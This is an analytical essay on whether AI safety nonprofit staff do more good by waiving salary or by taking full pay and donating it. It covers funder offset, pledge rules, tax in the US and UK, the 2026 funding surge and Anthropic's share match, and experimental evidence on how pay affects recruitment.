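If Dana joins the lab and gives the nonprofit $360,000, the nonprofit also saves the $250,000 it would have spent on her, so it has $610,000 in place of her work. If it can hire two people like her, it will have $110,000 left over and be better off than if it had employed her. If it can't find anyone nearly as good, the money won't replace her work. The lab also gains her work, which may be good or bad for safety depending on what she does there. And she may be unable to give away her equity for some time.

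When Maya waives part of her salary, by contrast, she still does the same work. The only difference is where the money goes, so the comparison doesn't depend on the value of her work.

The pay that charity staff give up is a poor measure of how much good they do. One writer tried to use it that way. In his example, a malaria charity saves a life for every €3,000 in donations, and its staff have accepted €100 less than they could have earned elsewhere, so he credits them with about 3% of the life saved. Staff who earned a full commercial salary would get no credit, and he accepted that people who could give more by earning elsewhere should do so if that work suits them better. But if an employee on full pay finds a way to deliver bed nets at half the cost, the charity can save far more lives. A volunteer who does the job badly may save none, despite giving up a whole salary.

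At the end of 2026, Dana's work may be worth more to the field than her money. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that many current lab employees could do more good by starting their own projects. But Coefficient Giving has a great deal of money to give away, and a small group that has just lost a grant might well prefer the $360,000.

### What still differs when the sums are equal

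Even if Maya's employer gets the full benefit of the pay she waives, waiving it leaves her less free than donating it. If she takes the full $300,000, she can give $80,000 to her employer this year and to another charity next year, and give nothing in a year when her mother needs care. If she has waived the money, she has to ask for her full salary back. Her colleagues may take that as a sign she has lost faith in the organisation, which could discourage her from asking even if her contract gives her the right.

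Employers can also press staff to accept lower pay more easily than they can press them to donate. If funders treated waived pay as evidence that staff believed in an organisation, managers would have a reason to encourage it. The employee who favoured waiving pay warned against this, and added that waived pay would be poor evidence anyway because it would mostly reflect whether the organisation had a culture of waiving pay.

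A donation is easier to prove than waived pay. Maya would get a receipt for a gift of $80,000, but if she waives that much salary, the most she can get is a letter from her employer. A mortgage lender will count only the $220,000 she is paid, and a journalist who checks whether she gives as much as she claims may find no gifts at all. Some organisations address this by publishing the figures. For example, the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists its employees' salary sacrifices on its website.

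Benefits linked to salary fall as well. If the nonprofit matches pension contributions up to 8% of salary, as METR does, it would add up to $24,000 a year to Maya's pension on a salary of $300,000 and up to $17,600 on $220,000. Waiving $80,000 could therefore cost her $6,400 a year more than donating it would, and save the nonprofit $86,400. She would also have less room to save, because on $300,000 she could put off donating to build up an emergency fund.

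People disagree about whether accepting a low salary reduces someone's later pay. One participant in the debate thought a future employer would look at what a candidate had actually earned. A former technology worker replied that people returning to industry can get several companies to bid for them, and that their nonprofit salary is already so far below industry pay that a further cut makes no difference. At the time, 15 US states barred private employers from asking about past pay. The risk is probably greatest for people who began their careers at nonprofits, because an employer who knows little else about them may assume that a low salary meant a junior job.

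The employer also faces a cost when Maya leaves. Her replacement may want the full $300,000, but the accounts have for years listed the job at $220,000. If four colleagues had made the same arrangement and all five left, the nonprofit would need another $400,000 a year. It may not have set aside what it saved on their salaries, and if its main donor cut its grant to match the lower salaries, the nonprofit had no savings to set aside.

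Hidden sacrifices also make it harder to compare charities. At a charity with a budget of $300,000 to $500,000, two founders who each take $30,000 to $40,000 instead of $80,000 to $100,000 can cut its costs by about a quarter. Donors may then prefer it to a charity that does better work but pays normal salaries. Evaluators could avoid this by assuming a standard salary for each job, whatever the founders take. The charity could also record the full salary as a cost and the unpaid part as a donation, so that its board and donors know what the job will cost when someone else does it.

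### How Giving What We Can counts salary sacrifice

Adams's session gives two conditions for counting lower pay towards Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. The charity's staff describe them as guidance rather than a formal position. The employee must believe that the forgone pay does at least as much good at their employer as it would at any other nonprofit. They must also have been able to receive that pay for their current job, and still be able to start receiving it whenever they wish.

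An employee meets the second condition if their contract salary is $300,000 and they tell the employer to pay out 90% of it. A founder also meets it if their board and funders have approved a salary of $300,000 and they take $270,000. People who are confident they could have negotiated more, but never formally checked, don't meet it. Inflating the contract salary in order to "give up" the excess doesn't count either.

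The question came from someone running a nonprofit in India on a salary that barely covered expenses. Other employers there, even nonprofits, would have paid at least 50% more, but this nonprofit could not pay much more. Under the guidance, none of that difference counts toward the pledge. The staff suggested giving less in years when money was tight and making up for it later, since the pledge covers a lifetime, or taking a shorter trial pledge of 1% to 10%.

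Taking a lower-paid job to do good doesn't count either. Giving What We Can's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* says that people who left better-paid work still owe the full amount, but that they might resign from the pledge if it prevents them from doing more useful work. Adams gave up about 30% of a corporate salary to join the charity and still donates at least 10% of the new one. Giving What We Can's *How do pledge members calculate income* generally defines income as gross salary, so Dana would owe $22,000 a year on a nonprofit salary of $220,000, despite having turned down far more at the lab. Maya would owe $30,000 on her contract salary of $300,000, and the $80,000 she waives would more than cover it if she met both conditions.

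One reader objected that someone who turns down twice their salary is already giving up half their possible income, which seems to fit the spirit of the pledge. The staff replied that they wanted a simple rule that didn't depend on guesses about other careers, and that regular giving is also valuable as a habit and an example to others. Their rule suits a public pledge because it relies on a contract, which anyone can check, rather than a guess at what a lab might have paid, but it isn't designed to measure who has sacrificed the most. The guidance also lets people judge funder offset for themselves, though it advises them to consider it if their employer has plenty of money.

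### The funding outlook at the end of 2026

Many of these nonprofits now have plenty of money, or expect to soon. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. One grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was for $160 million, or 2,000 times Maya's sacrifice.

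Other funders are growing too. In mid-2026 Manifund expected Longview to direct about $350 million to AI safety that year, up from $60 million. It expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss funder. With Coefficient and the smaller funders, the total is nearly $1.8 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Some of these figures are guesses. For example, Manifund got Longview's by doubling the funder's total for the first half of the year.

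Anthropic's flotation in November could bring in much more. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of money, all of which depend on the share price. The table uses the closing price on 23 November, $87.64 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | When charities could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
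| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 at the earliest opportunity the sale restrictions guarantee |

Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the restrictions end, by mid-May 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Their pledge isn't legally binding, and Anthropic described it in its own filing as a "voluntary, revocable" statement of intent. Employees' gifts may also reach charities later than these dates, because many will go through donor-advised funds, which hold a donor's money until the donor recommends a grant. The law sets no deadline for paying it out.

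The totals can change quickly. Canelakes reports that the fund, the employees' shares and the match were estimated at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Four days later the same shares were worth $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is about 20 times what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety nonprofits. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use the new fund for other giving, perhaps including help with AI's effects on jobs. Employees may be more interested in safety, since some have close ties to effective altruism. If 1% of their shares and the match went to AI safety nonprofits, those nonprofits would receive $700 million, more than the main funders gave in 2025. But Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's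 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that nonprofits weren't counting on getting money right away, and quotes the head of one philanthropic group as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

### Why plentiful money lowers the value of a sacrifice

An extra dollar usually does less good when a field already has a lot of money, because the best projects get funded first. If the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its spending, a common assumption in economics, tripling the spending cuts the value of one more dollar to a third. Maya's $80,000 would then do as much good as about $27,000 did before the increase.

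Some evidence suggests that the fall has been less steep than this. When Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff, its yearly grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million, and one of its grantmakers judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. The team had enough projects worth funding but too few people to assess them. The grantmaker's judgment is a funder's opinion of its own grants, and it covers a period before the largest increases.

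But a shortage of grantmakers also makes Maya's sacrifice less useful. Coefficient Giving calls staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact". If it cuts her employer's grant by $80,000, it has another $80,000 to give away but no extra staff to decide where, so the money may go unspent for a while. Coefficient also encourages its strongest grantees to plan for higher salaries. At those organisations, W is more likely to be a real offer because the funder is willing to pay it, but that also means the nonprofit has less need for the money Maya gives up.

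If Maya wants to waive pay, she will probably do more good by doing so in the months before Anthropic's employees can donate than in the years after. Suppose a nonprofit will receive $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would add 10% to its budget this year, but only 1% next year. Coefficient also thinks money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

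Some groups will still be short of money. Private foundations can't fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, and large donors avoid some work because it is politically controversial. Donors who made their money at an AI company may not want to pay for campaigns to halt AI development. A salary sacrifice at a group like this could be worth nearly its full amount, because no large funder would otherwise provide the money.

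The expected money may also fail to arrive. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was paying for a rapid expansion of AI safety work when it collapsed in 2022, and people who had left other jobs to join the field had to compete for much less funding. A nonprofit with a low payroll would survive a loss like this more easily. But Maya can offer the same protection by taking her full salary and saving the extra $80,000 a year. She can give the savings to her employer if it loses funding, or to someone else if it doesn't.

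## How tax and donation matching change the comparison

Before tax, Maya's employer is equally well off whether she waives $80,000 of her $300,000 salary or earns the money and gives it back. After tax, waiving is usually better because she owes nothing on pay she never receives. A donation can reduce her income tax but not her payroll taxes. The advantage of waiving can be under 10% or over 80%, depending mainly on whether she can deduct the gift. Donating is better when she can give shares that have risen in value, or when an employer matches the gift.

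### A $300,000 salary in California

Maya is single, lives in California and has no other income. In 2026, the federal tax rates for a single person's taxable income, which is income after deductions, are 24% between $105,700 and $201,775, 32% from there to $256,225, and 35% from there to $640,600 (IRS, 2025). Maya can either take a standard deduction of $16,100 or itemise, which means deducting specific expenses such as state taxes, mortgage interest and charitable gifts.

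In 2025, California charged 9.3% on taxable income between $72,724 and $371,479 (California Franchise Tax Board, *2025 California Tax Rate Schedules*). For 2026, the thresholds rose by about 3.4% and the rates stayed the same (ustax.tools, *california income tax brackets 2026*). The whole $80,000 therefore falls in the 9.3% band.

Payroll taxes are smaller at this level of pay. Social Security tax is 6.2% each for employee and employer, but the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* shows that it stops at $184,500 of wages, so it is the same on $220,000 as on $300,000. Employee and employer each pay 1.45% Medicare tax on all wages. A single employee pays another 0.9% on wages above $200,000, according to the IRS's *Publication 505*. California takes 1.3% of all wages for disability insurance, according to the California EDD's *Contribution Rates, Withholding Schedules,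 and Meals and Lodging Values*, but its payroll taxes on employers apply only to the first $7,000 of wages. On the last $80,000 of her salary, Maya pays 3.65%, or $2,920, and the nonprofit pays 1.45%, or $1,160, and neither gets any of this back if she donates the money.

Three federal rules on charitable deductions began in 2026:

- People who itemise can deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of adjusted gross income, which for Maya is her salary. Her first $1,500 of gifts earns no deduction.
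- People who take the standard deduction can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts as well. Accounting Today's *Charitable deduction gets caps, floors and haircuts in OBBBA* notes that gifts to donor-advised funds and private foundations don't count.
- People in the top tax bracket, which starts at $640,600 for a single person, save at most about 35 cents per dollar deducted, although they pay tax at 37%. Maya earns too little for this to affect her.

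An older rule limits deductible gifts to 60% of adjusted gross income, or $180,000 for Maya. CPA Practice Advisor reports that the 2025 tax law made this limit permanent.

The table compares each choice with taking the full $300,000 and keeping it. The first two columns assume that Maya itemises and has $30,000 of other deductions (about $24,000 in California income tax and $6,000 in mortgage interest). For simplicity, that total stays fixed, although her state tax would fall, reducing the total by almost the same amount whether she waived or donated. The table also assumes that California lets her deduct the whole gift if she itemises.

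| | Itemises, waives $80,000 | Itemises, donates $80,000 | Standard deduction, waives $80,000 | Standard deduction, donates $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax saved | $25,071 | $24,711 | $26,430 | $350 |
| California income tax saved | $7,440 | $7,440 | $7,440 | $0 |
| Maya's payroll taxes saved | $2,920 | $0 | $2,920 | $0 |
| Cost to Maya after tax | $44,569 | $47,849 | $43,210 | $79,650 |
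| Gain to the nonprofit | $81,160 | $80,000 | $81,160 | $80,000 |

If Maya itemises, donating costs her $3,280 more than waiving and brings the nonprofit $1,160 less. Waiving costs her $44,569. At that cost she could donate only about $75,100, so the nonprofit gets about 8% more if she waives. If she thinks another charity would do 10% more good with each dollar, she has reason to take her full salary and give there. Waiving would also lose its advantage over giving to an equally good charity that kept the whole gift if a funder cut her employer's grant by a tenth of the pay she waived.

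The last column comes close to what happens when a gift isn't deductible at all, though nobody in Maya's position would choose it, because her California tax alone is larger than the standard deduction. The IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* allows deductions only for gifts to qualified organisations, which rules out gifts to individuals, political candidates and most lobbying groups. If Maya took her full salary to support candidates, she would have about $44,600 of the $80,000 left after tax. This would make sense only if she thought a dollar did at least 1.8 times as much good in politics as at her employer.

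### Smaller salaries and smaller gifts

Tax makes more difference to lower-paid staff, who often don't have enough deductions to itemise. For example, an events assistant in Texas, which has no state income tax, might earn $90,000 and want to give up $8,000. Waiving that pay saves the assistant 22% in federal income tax and 7.65% in payroll taxes, so it costs them $5,628. The nonprofit saves $8,612 because it also avoids 7.65% in payroll taxes.

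If the assistant takes the full salary and donates, only the first $1,000 is deductible. For the same $5,628, they could give about $5,850, so waiving delivers 47% more. Part of this gain can come at the cost of a smaller pension, because pay below the $184,500 limit counts towards Social Security benefits. Maya's pension isn't affected, since her pay is above the limit either way.

The assistant could narrow the gap by saving up and making one large gift every few years, which Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction* calls "bunching". Giving $24,000 once in three years would make itemising worthwhile and save about $1,640 in tax, compared with $660 for three yearly gifts of $8,000. Waiving $8,000 a year for three years would save the assistant about $7,100.

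### Why Maya has to waive pay before she earns it

Maya avoids tax on waived pay only if she gives it up before she does the work. US tax law generally treats pay as received once the employee is free to draw it, even if she leaves it with her employer. She also can't avoid the tax by promising the money to someone else. In *Lucas v. Earl* (1930), the Supreme Court taxed a lawyer on all his earnings, although he had agreed years earlier that half would belong to his wife.

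An employee can refuse pay, though. In 1927 A. P. Giannini, the founder of what became Bank of America, told the board of another company he ran that he would take no more pay that year, and suggested it do something worthwhile with the money. The company gave $1.5 million to the University of California. In 1942 a federal appeals court ruled that Giannini owed no tax on the pay he refused, because he had neither received it nor directed where it went. So Maya can waive next year's pay and let the nonprofit decide how to use it, but if she tells it to send the $80,000 to a malaria charity, the IRS may treat the money as her income.

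This can conflict with Giving What We Can's guidance, which counts forgone pay towards a pledge only if the employee could start receiving it whenever they wished. If Maya's contract gives her $300,000 and she has asked the nonprofit to pay out $220,000 for now, the IRS could argue that the other $80,000 was hers to draw. A safer agreement would let her return to full pay for future months but never claim the forgone pay for months she has already worked. That should still meet the guidance, since she can start receiving the full amount again.

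The nonprofit also can't offer Maya $300,000 on condition that she gives $80,000 back. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, describes a charitable contribution as voluntary and made without expecting anything of equal value in return. A payment she has to make to keep her job isn't voluntary, and she would expect the job in return. Employees also generally can't sign away their right to the minimum wage.

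### Giving shares instead of waiving salary

Someone who owns shares that have gone up in value can often do better by taking full pay and donating the shares. Suppose Maya once worked at a technology company and has shares that cost her $20,000 and are now worth $80,000. If she sold them, she would owe $16,860 in tax on the $60,000 gain: 15% in federal capital gains tax, 3.8% in federal tax on investment income, and 9.3% to California.

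If she gives the shares to a charity, neither she nor the charity pays tax on the gain. As long as she has held them for more than a year, she can usually deduct their full market value, up to 30% of her adjusted gross income ($90,000).

She could waive $80,000 of pay and sell the shares to help cover her living costs, or she could take her full salary and donate the shares to her employer. Donating them leaves her about $13,600 better off, while the nonprofit gets $1,160 less. Her gain is smaller if she would otherwise have kept the shares for many years, because she would have put off the tax anyway. Many people who move from labs or technology companies to safety nonprofits own shares like these, so waiving salary may be an expensive way for them to give.

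### Waived pay and donations in the United Kingdom

In Britain, waiving salary has a larger tax advantage than for Maya, mainly because employers pay more payroll tax. In the 2026–27 tax year, employers pay National Insurance of 15% on each employee's earnings above £5,000. Employees pay 8% on earnings between £12,570 and £50,270, and 2% above that. Income tax in England is 20% up to £50,270 for most people, and 40% from there up to £125,140.

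An engineer in London who earns £80,000 can give up £10,000 in three ways. She can waive the pay before she earns it. She can use Payroll Giving, where her employer deducts the gift from her pay before calculating income tax, though she still pays National Insurance on it. Or she can give the charity £8,000 of her taxed income through Gift Aid. The charity claims £2,000 from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, and she claims back another £2,000 because she pays tax at 40%.

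| | Waives £10,000 | Payroll Giving | Gift Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax relief | £4,000 | £4,000 | £4,000, half of it paid to the charity |
| Employee's National Insurance saved | £200 | £0 | £0 |
| Cost to the engineer | £5,800 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Employer's National Insurance saved | £1,500 | £0 | £0 |
| Gain to the charity | £11,500 | £10,000 | £10,000 |

Waiving costs the engineer £5,800. She could instead give about £9,670 through Gift Aid or Payroll Giving at the same cost to her, before any fee that a Payroll Giving agency charges. Waiving delivers 19% more than that. The advantage is 28% for a colleague on £40,000, because waiving would save the colleague National Insurance at 8% instead of 2%.

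As in the United States, the engineer has to waive the pay before she becomes entitled to it. Her employer can't claim Gift Aid on waived pay, because she hasn't given the employer any money.

In British payroll, "salary sacrifice" means giving up salary in exchange for a benefit. An engineer who swaps £5,000 of salary for £5,000 of extra pension contributions saves her employer only the National Insurance on that amount. Since 2017 most benefits obtained this way have lost their income tax advantage, with exceptions such as pensions and bicycles. An engineer who wants to leave money with a charity should therefore ask for a lower salary or a "waiver", because the payroll department may take "salary sacrifice" as a request for a benefit.

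### How Anthropic matches its employees' gifts

In a donation match, an employer promises to add to an employee's charitable gifts at a set rate. Anthropic matches gifts of its own shares. Canelakes reports from plan documents that the company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees give, and one for every share that newer employees give. About half of the staff take part.

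The match covers only part of each person's equity. People who joined by the end of 2024 can reportedly have up to half of their grant matched at 3-to-1, and have kept those terms. People who joined later can reportedly have up to a quarter matched at 1-to-1.

If an early employee gives $100 of shares within the limit, the company adds $300 and charity receives $400. If a newer employee gives $100, the company adds $100. Canelakes quotes estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the match will add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged shares by value qualify for the 3-to-1 match.

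Anthropic pays the match in its own shares, which Pollard identifies as Class N common stock. This uses no cash but has a cost for other shareholders. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match appeared as a non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before its IPO.

The value of the $400 gift and match can change a lot before a charity receives it. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, so $400 of shares at the opening price would have been worth about $314 two trading days later. The restrictions on employees' shares leave months for the price to move further.

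Donor-advised funds can add a further delay, because employees can claim the tax deduction as soon as the shares enter the fund and have no tax reason to hurry after that. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told Pollard that he expects this younger generation to give more quickly than earlier donors. Nash is well placed to see how Daffy's customers behave, but he also has an interest in attracting more of them.

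### What the match means for choosing an employer

The match could affect Dana's choice between the nonprofit and the lab. Suppose her lab offer includes $1 million in shares over four years and Anthropic's matching terms for new employees. If she donates a quarter of the shares, or $62,500 a year, the company donates another $62,500 a year.

In the broad version of the equivalence argument, Dana joins the lab and donates the $360,000 difference between the two packages. About $350,000 of that is taxable pay, and the rest is benefits she can't give away. She would owe about $12,800 in payroll taxes on the $350,000, and no deduction would reduce that. If she lived on what the nonprofit would have paid her, she could donate roughly $336,000 a year, and the match would bring the total to about $400,000. The match would therefore add more than she would lose in tax by earning the money first.

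More money is at stake for someone who joined Anthropic early and is thinking of leaving. If she has $400,000 of shares still to earn and would give away half of them at the 3-to-1 rate, staying would bring charities $800,000. If she leaves, she loses both the shares and the match. She may still do more good at the nonprofit, but her work there has to be worth more than the $800,000 plus the net effect of her work at the lab, which could be good or harmful.

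While Maya works at a nonprofit, donation matching gives her no reason to prefer donating part of her salary to waiving it. Anthropic doesn't match her gifts, and her own employer has no shares to match them with. The nonprofit could match staff donations in cash, but the money would come from its funders, who could have given it to the same charities themselves.

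## How pay affects who applies and who accepts

In Maya's example, she works at the nonprofit whether she waives pay or donates it. But a nonprofit's salaries also affect who applies for its jobs and who accepts its offers. People who favour market pay rely heavily on this point.

### The recruitment argument

Higher pay can attract more applicants and persuade more people to accept offers. It can also lead to a better hire, because the best of 20 candidates is likely to be better than the best of 10.

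How much a larger applicant pool improves the best candidate depends on how widely people differ. Suppose engineers' output averages 100 and follows a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them between 85 and 115. The best of 10 random candidates would have an expected output of 123, and the best of 20 would have 128. Doubling a pool of 200 would raise the expected best by only about three points, from 141.

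The gain from doubling the pool is far larger if a few people do most of the valuable work. On that bell curve, the top 1% of engineers do 1.4% of the work. If they did 10% of it, and output followed a Pareto distribution (a standard model for very unequal quantities such as wealth), doubling the pool would raise the best applicant's expected output by about 41%, whether the pool started with 10 people or 200. Research may be closer to this case, since one good idea can set the direction for a whole team, but there is little hard data on AI safety work.

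The employer also has to recognise the best candidate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, points out that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. If candidates' test scores have a 0.5 correlation with their later output, the gain from having 20 candidates instead of 10, assuming a bell curve, falls from five points to two and a half.

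Many safety nonprofits already have plenty of applicants. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complains that every new role on the charity's job board seems to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials. The 2026 review includes similar accounts of jobs in operations and programme management, but also reports that almost none of the applicants met the employers' expectations. If 300 people apply and three are suitable, another 300 like them would add three more suitable candidates and 300 more applications to read. A higher salary is more useful if it attracts experienced people in particular, which it may, because they usually have the best-paid alternatives.

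MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that technical organisations mainly lack senior people who can supervise others. Extra junior applicants can't fix that shortage, even if they are excellent, but higher pay for senior researchers might if it brings in people from labs or universities and not just from other safety nonprofits.

### An experiment with advertised pay in Mexico

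One way to test these claims is to advertise the same job at different wages, chosen at random. Comparing organisations that pay well with ones that don't is a poorer test, because they also differ in reputation, location and type of work.

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Their job was to find gaps in public services and work with local authorities to fill them. The government faced the same dilemma as safety nonprofits. Wages that were too low might attract bad candidates, but wages that were too high might attract people who cared only about money (Dal Bó and Finan 2018, *Institutions, State Capabilities, and Development*).

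The economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi used the recruitment drive to find out. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that 65 of the 106 recruitment sites advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) and the other 41 at 3,750 pesos. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured their intelligence, personality and commitment to public service.

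Applicants at the higher-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test, or about three IQ points. They had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, so the higher wage attracted people with better outside options. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of public-service motivation, which covered traits such as compassion and belief in social justice. That difference is small, and applicants for a government job have a reason to sound public-spirited. But the government had feared the opposite, and *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) found no evidence that higher pay attracted less motivated people.

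The economists then randomly chose which of the 1,875 applicants above a minimum test score to offer jobs. About 43% of those offered the lower wage accepted. According to J-PAL, the acceptance rate was 15 percentage points higher at the higher wage, even though the applicants offered it had earned more before. The higher wage also made up for some drawbacks of the job, such as distance from home. Every extra 10 kilometres reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage and made almost no difference at the higher one.

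The experiment didn't examine how well the agents did their jobs. Two later experiments did look at performance, in community health work.

### Later experiments in Zambia and Uganda

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, studied a national recruitment drive for a new health job in Zambia. They varied whether the recruitment advertised career opportunities, but kept the wage the same. Advertising career opportunities attracted applicants who cared less about helping others on average, but only among the less talented. The more talented applicants it attracted were as prosocial as the rest, and they got the jobs. Ashraf and colleagues found that these hires did better work, and that child malnutrition fell by 25%. An employer that hires only from the top of the pool can therefore accept a worse average applicant.

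The Ugandan results are less favourable to high pay. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Erika Deserranno (2019) varied what people heard about likely earnings in a new job promoting health in villages. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and filled more vacancies, but put off some of the most socially motivated people. Hires with that motivation tended to stay longer and perform better. Because the job was new, people treated the pay as a clue to how much the work would help the community. Most applicants to a safety nonprofit already know what it does, so they probably infer less from its salaries.

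### What carries over to small research organisations

The Mexican results support the claim that people with better alternatives respond to pay, and weaken the claim that such people must care less about the work. Both points probably apply to engineers too, but it is much harder to tell from these results how large the effects would be for them.

Applicants in Mexico had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job. The lower wage was 12% less than that and the higher wage 17% more, so raising the wage by a third turned a typical applicant's pay cut into a raise. If a nonprofit raises its offer to Dana by the same proportion, from $220,000 to about $293,000, she still gives up nearly $290,000 a year in total compensation by turning down the lab. The raise would make more difference to someone like Sam, whose best alternative pays $230,000.

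The Mexican government was also filling 350 similar posts and chose at random from everyone above a minimum score, so a better average applicant meant a better average hire. A nonprofit that wants one researcher gains only if higher pay brings in somebody better than its current first choice. J-PAL notes that higher wages are particularly useful to employers with little ability to screen applicants, but safety nonprofits screen heavily. The people MATS Research interviewed gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, so a talented stranger who applies because of the salary may be screened out.

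### What each extra hire costs

If a nonprofit with 20 staff on $200,000 each raises everyone's salary to $250,000 to recruit two more suitable people, its annual payroll rises from $4 million to $5.5 million. Each hire costs it $750,000 a year, because $1 million of the $1.5 million increase goes to existing staff.

With k extra hires, each one costs $250,000 plus a share of the $1 million in raises, or 250,000 + 1,000,000/k dollars. The cost per hire therefore depends on how many people the higher salary attracts. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage increase in available workers for each 1% increase in pay. In this example it is 0.4, since a 25% raise increases staff by 10%. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 2 in Mexico. With that elasticity, the same raise would bring in about 10 extra people at a cost of $350,000 each.

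| Who gets $250,000 | Extra staff | Extra cost per year | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | $1.5 million | $750,000 |
| Everyone, and one person stays who would have left | 3 | $1.7 million | $567,000 |
| Everyone, with an elasticity of 2 | 10 | $3.5 million | $350,000 |
| Two new hires and five colleagues in the same role | 2 | $750,000 | $375,000 |
| Two new hires only | 2 | $500,000 | $250,000 |

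The second row assumes that the nonprofit couldn't have replaced the person who left. A raise for existing staff is partly a payment to keep them, so counting only new hires makes the raise look more expensive than it is. But if one of the two new hires came from another safety nonprofit, the field has gained only one person for the $1.5 million.

Raising pay costs less when an organisation is small. With five existing staff instead of 20, the two hires would cost $375,000 each. A young nonprofit that expects to need higher salaries eventually will find the increase easier to afford early on.

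### What leaders say a good hire is worth

Surveys in 2017 and 2018 asked leaders of effective altruist organisations, including some that work on AI safety, how much money would make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working, for the organisation or anyone else, for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* reports the 2017 survey, and its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) compares the two. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked such leaders how much money it would take for them to accept an unfilled post, or the second-choice candidate instead of the first.

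| Year | Loss that leaders priced | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Recent hire stops work for three years (median) | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2018 | Recent hire stops work for three years (median) | $450,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 2024 | Post stays empty (average) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024 | Second choice instead of first (average) | $88,737 | $455,278 |

These figures are rough. In the 2018 survey, many people answered quickly, and the question was about someone the organisation had already found and trained. 80,000 Hours later said the precise numbers weren't a reliable guide for employers or funders. In 2024, the answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few high answers raise the averages. Most of the 25 people at the 2024 forum ran organisations that build the effective altruism community, so their answers may not apply to research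 groups.

Taken at face value, the 2024 figures favour higher pay for senior posts. An organisation that leaves a post empty saves the salary, so a hire's value should be compared with the cost of the raise beyond the new hires' own pay, which is $500,000 per hire per year in the example above. A senior hire valued at $1.45 million would justify that cost for almost three years, and a junior hire valued at $272,222 for about six months. The survey question didn't say how long the post would stay empty. If leaders were thinking of a single year, the raise is worth its cost for a senior hire however long they stay, but still not for a junior hire.

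Paying one outstanding person more is easier to justify. If an extra $50,000 a year secures the first-choice candidate for a senior post and they stay for three years, the nonprofit spends $150,000 to avoid a loss of $455,278. For a junior post the loss is $88,737, so the same offer would cost more than the loss it avoids.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey of AI safety leaders, gives no dollar values but lists shortages of chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Most of these people aren't choosing between a nonprofit and a lab research job, so matching labs' pay for engineers would do little to attract them.

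### Paying more only for new or scarce roles

If the nonprofit pays $250,000 only to the two new hires, it spends $50,000 more on each than the old salary and saves the $1 million that equal raises for existing staff would have cost. But the new hires may then earn 25% more than somebody who joined a year earlier on $200,000 to do the same job. When leaders were asked in the 2017 survey how they might spend more on attracting talent, about a third worried that they would have to raise everyone's pay to avoid resentment.

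An experiment with Indian factory workers suggests that unequal pay can discourage staff. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani paid some teams equally and others unequally. Unequal pay reduced output and attendance, except where workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. Researchers' output is hard to compare, so two people with the same job title may never agree on who deserves more. A pay gap between engineers and event organisers is easier to explain, because anyone can look up what other employers pay for each job.

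Unequal pay saves $1 million, a quarter of the old payroll. If the work of the 20 existing staff is worth exactly what they earn, resentment would have to reduce its value by a quarter to cancel the saving. If their work is worth four times their salaries, as many leaders seem to believe, a loss of about 6% would be enough.

Higher pay for scarce roles can also create new shortages. The 2026 review found that people who run university AI safety groups are natural candidates for jobs recruiting and training others for the field, but that most want to be researchers instead, partly because technical jobs tend to pay better. A nonprofit that raises only its researchers' pay may find it even harder to hire managers to support them.

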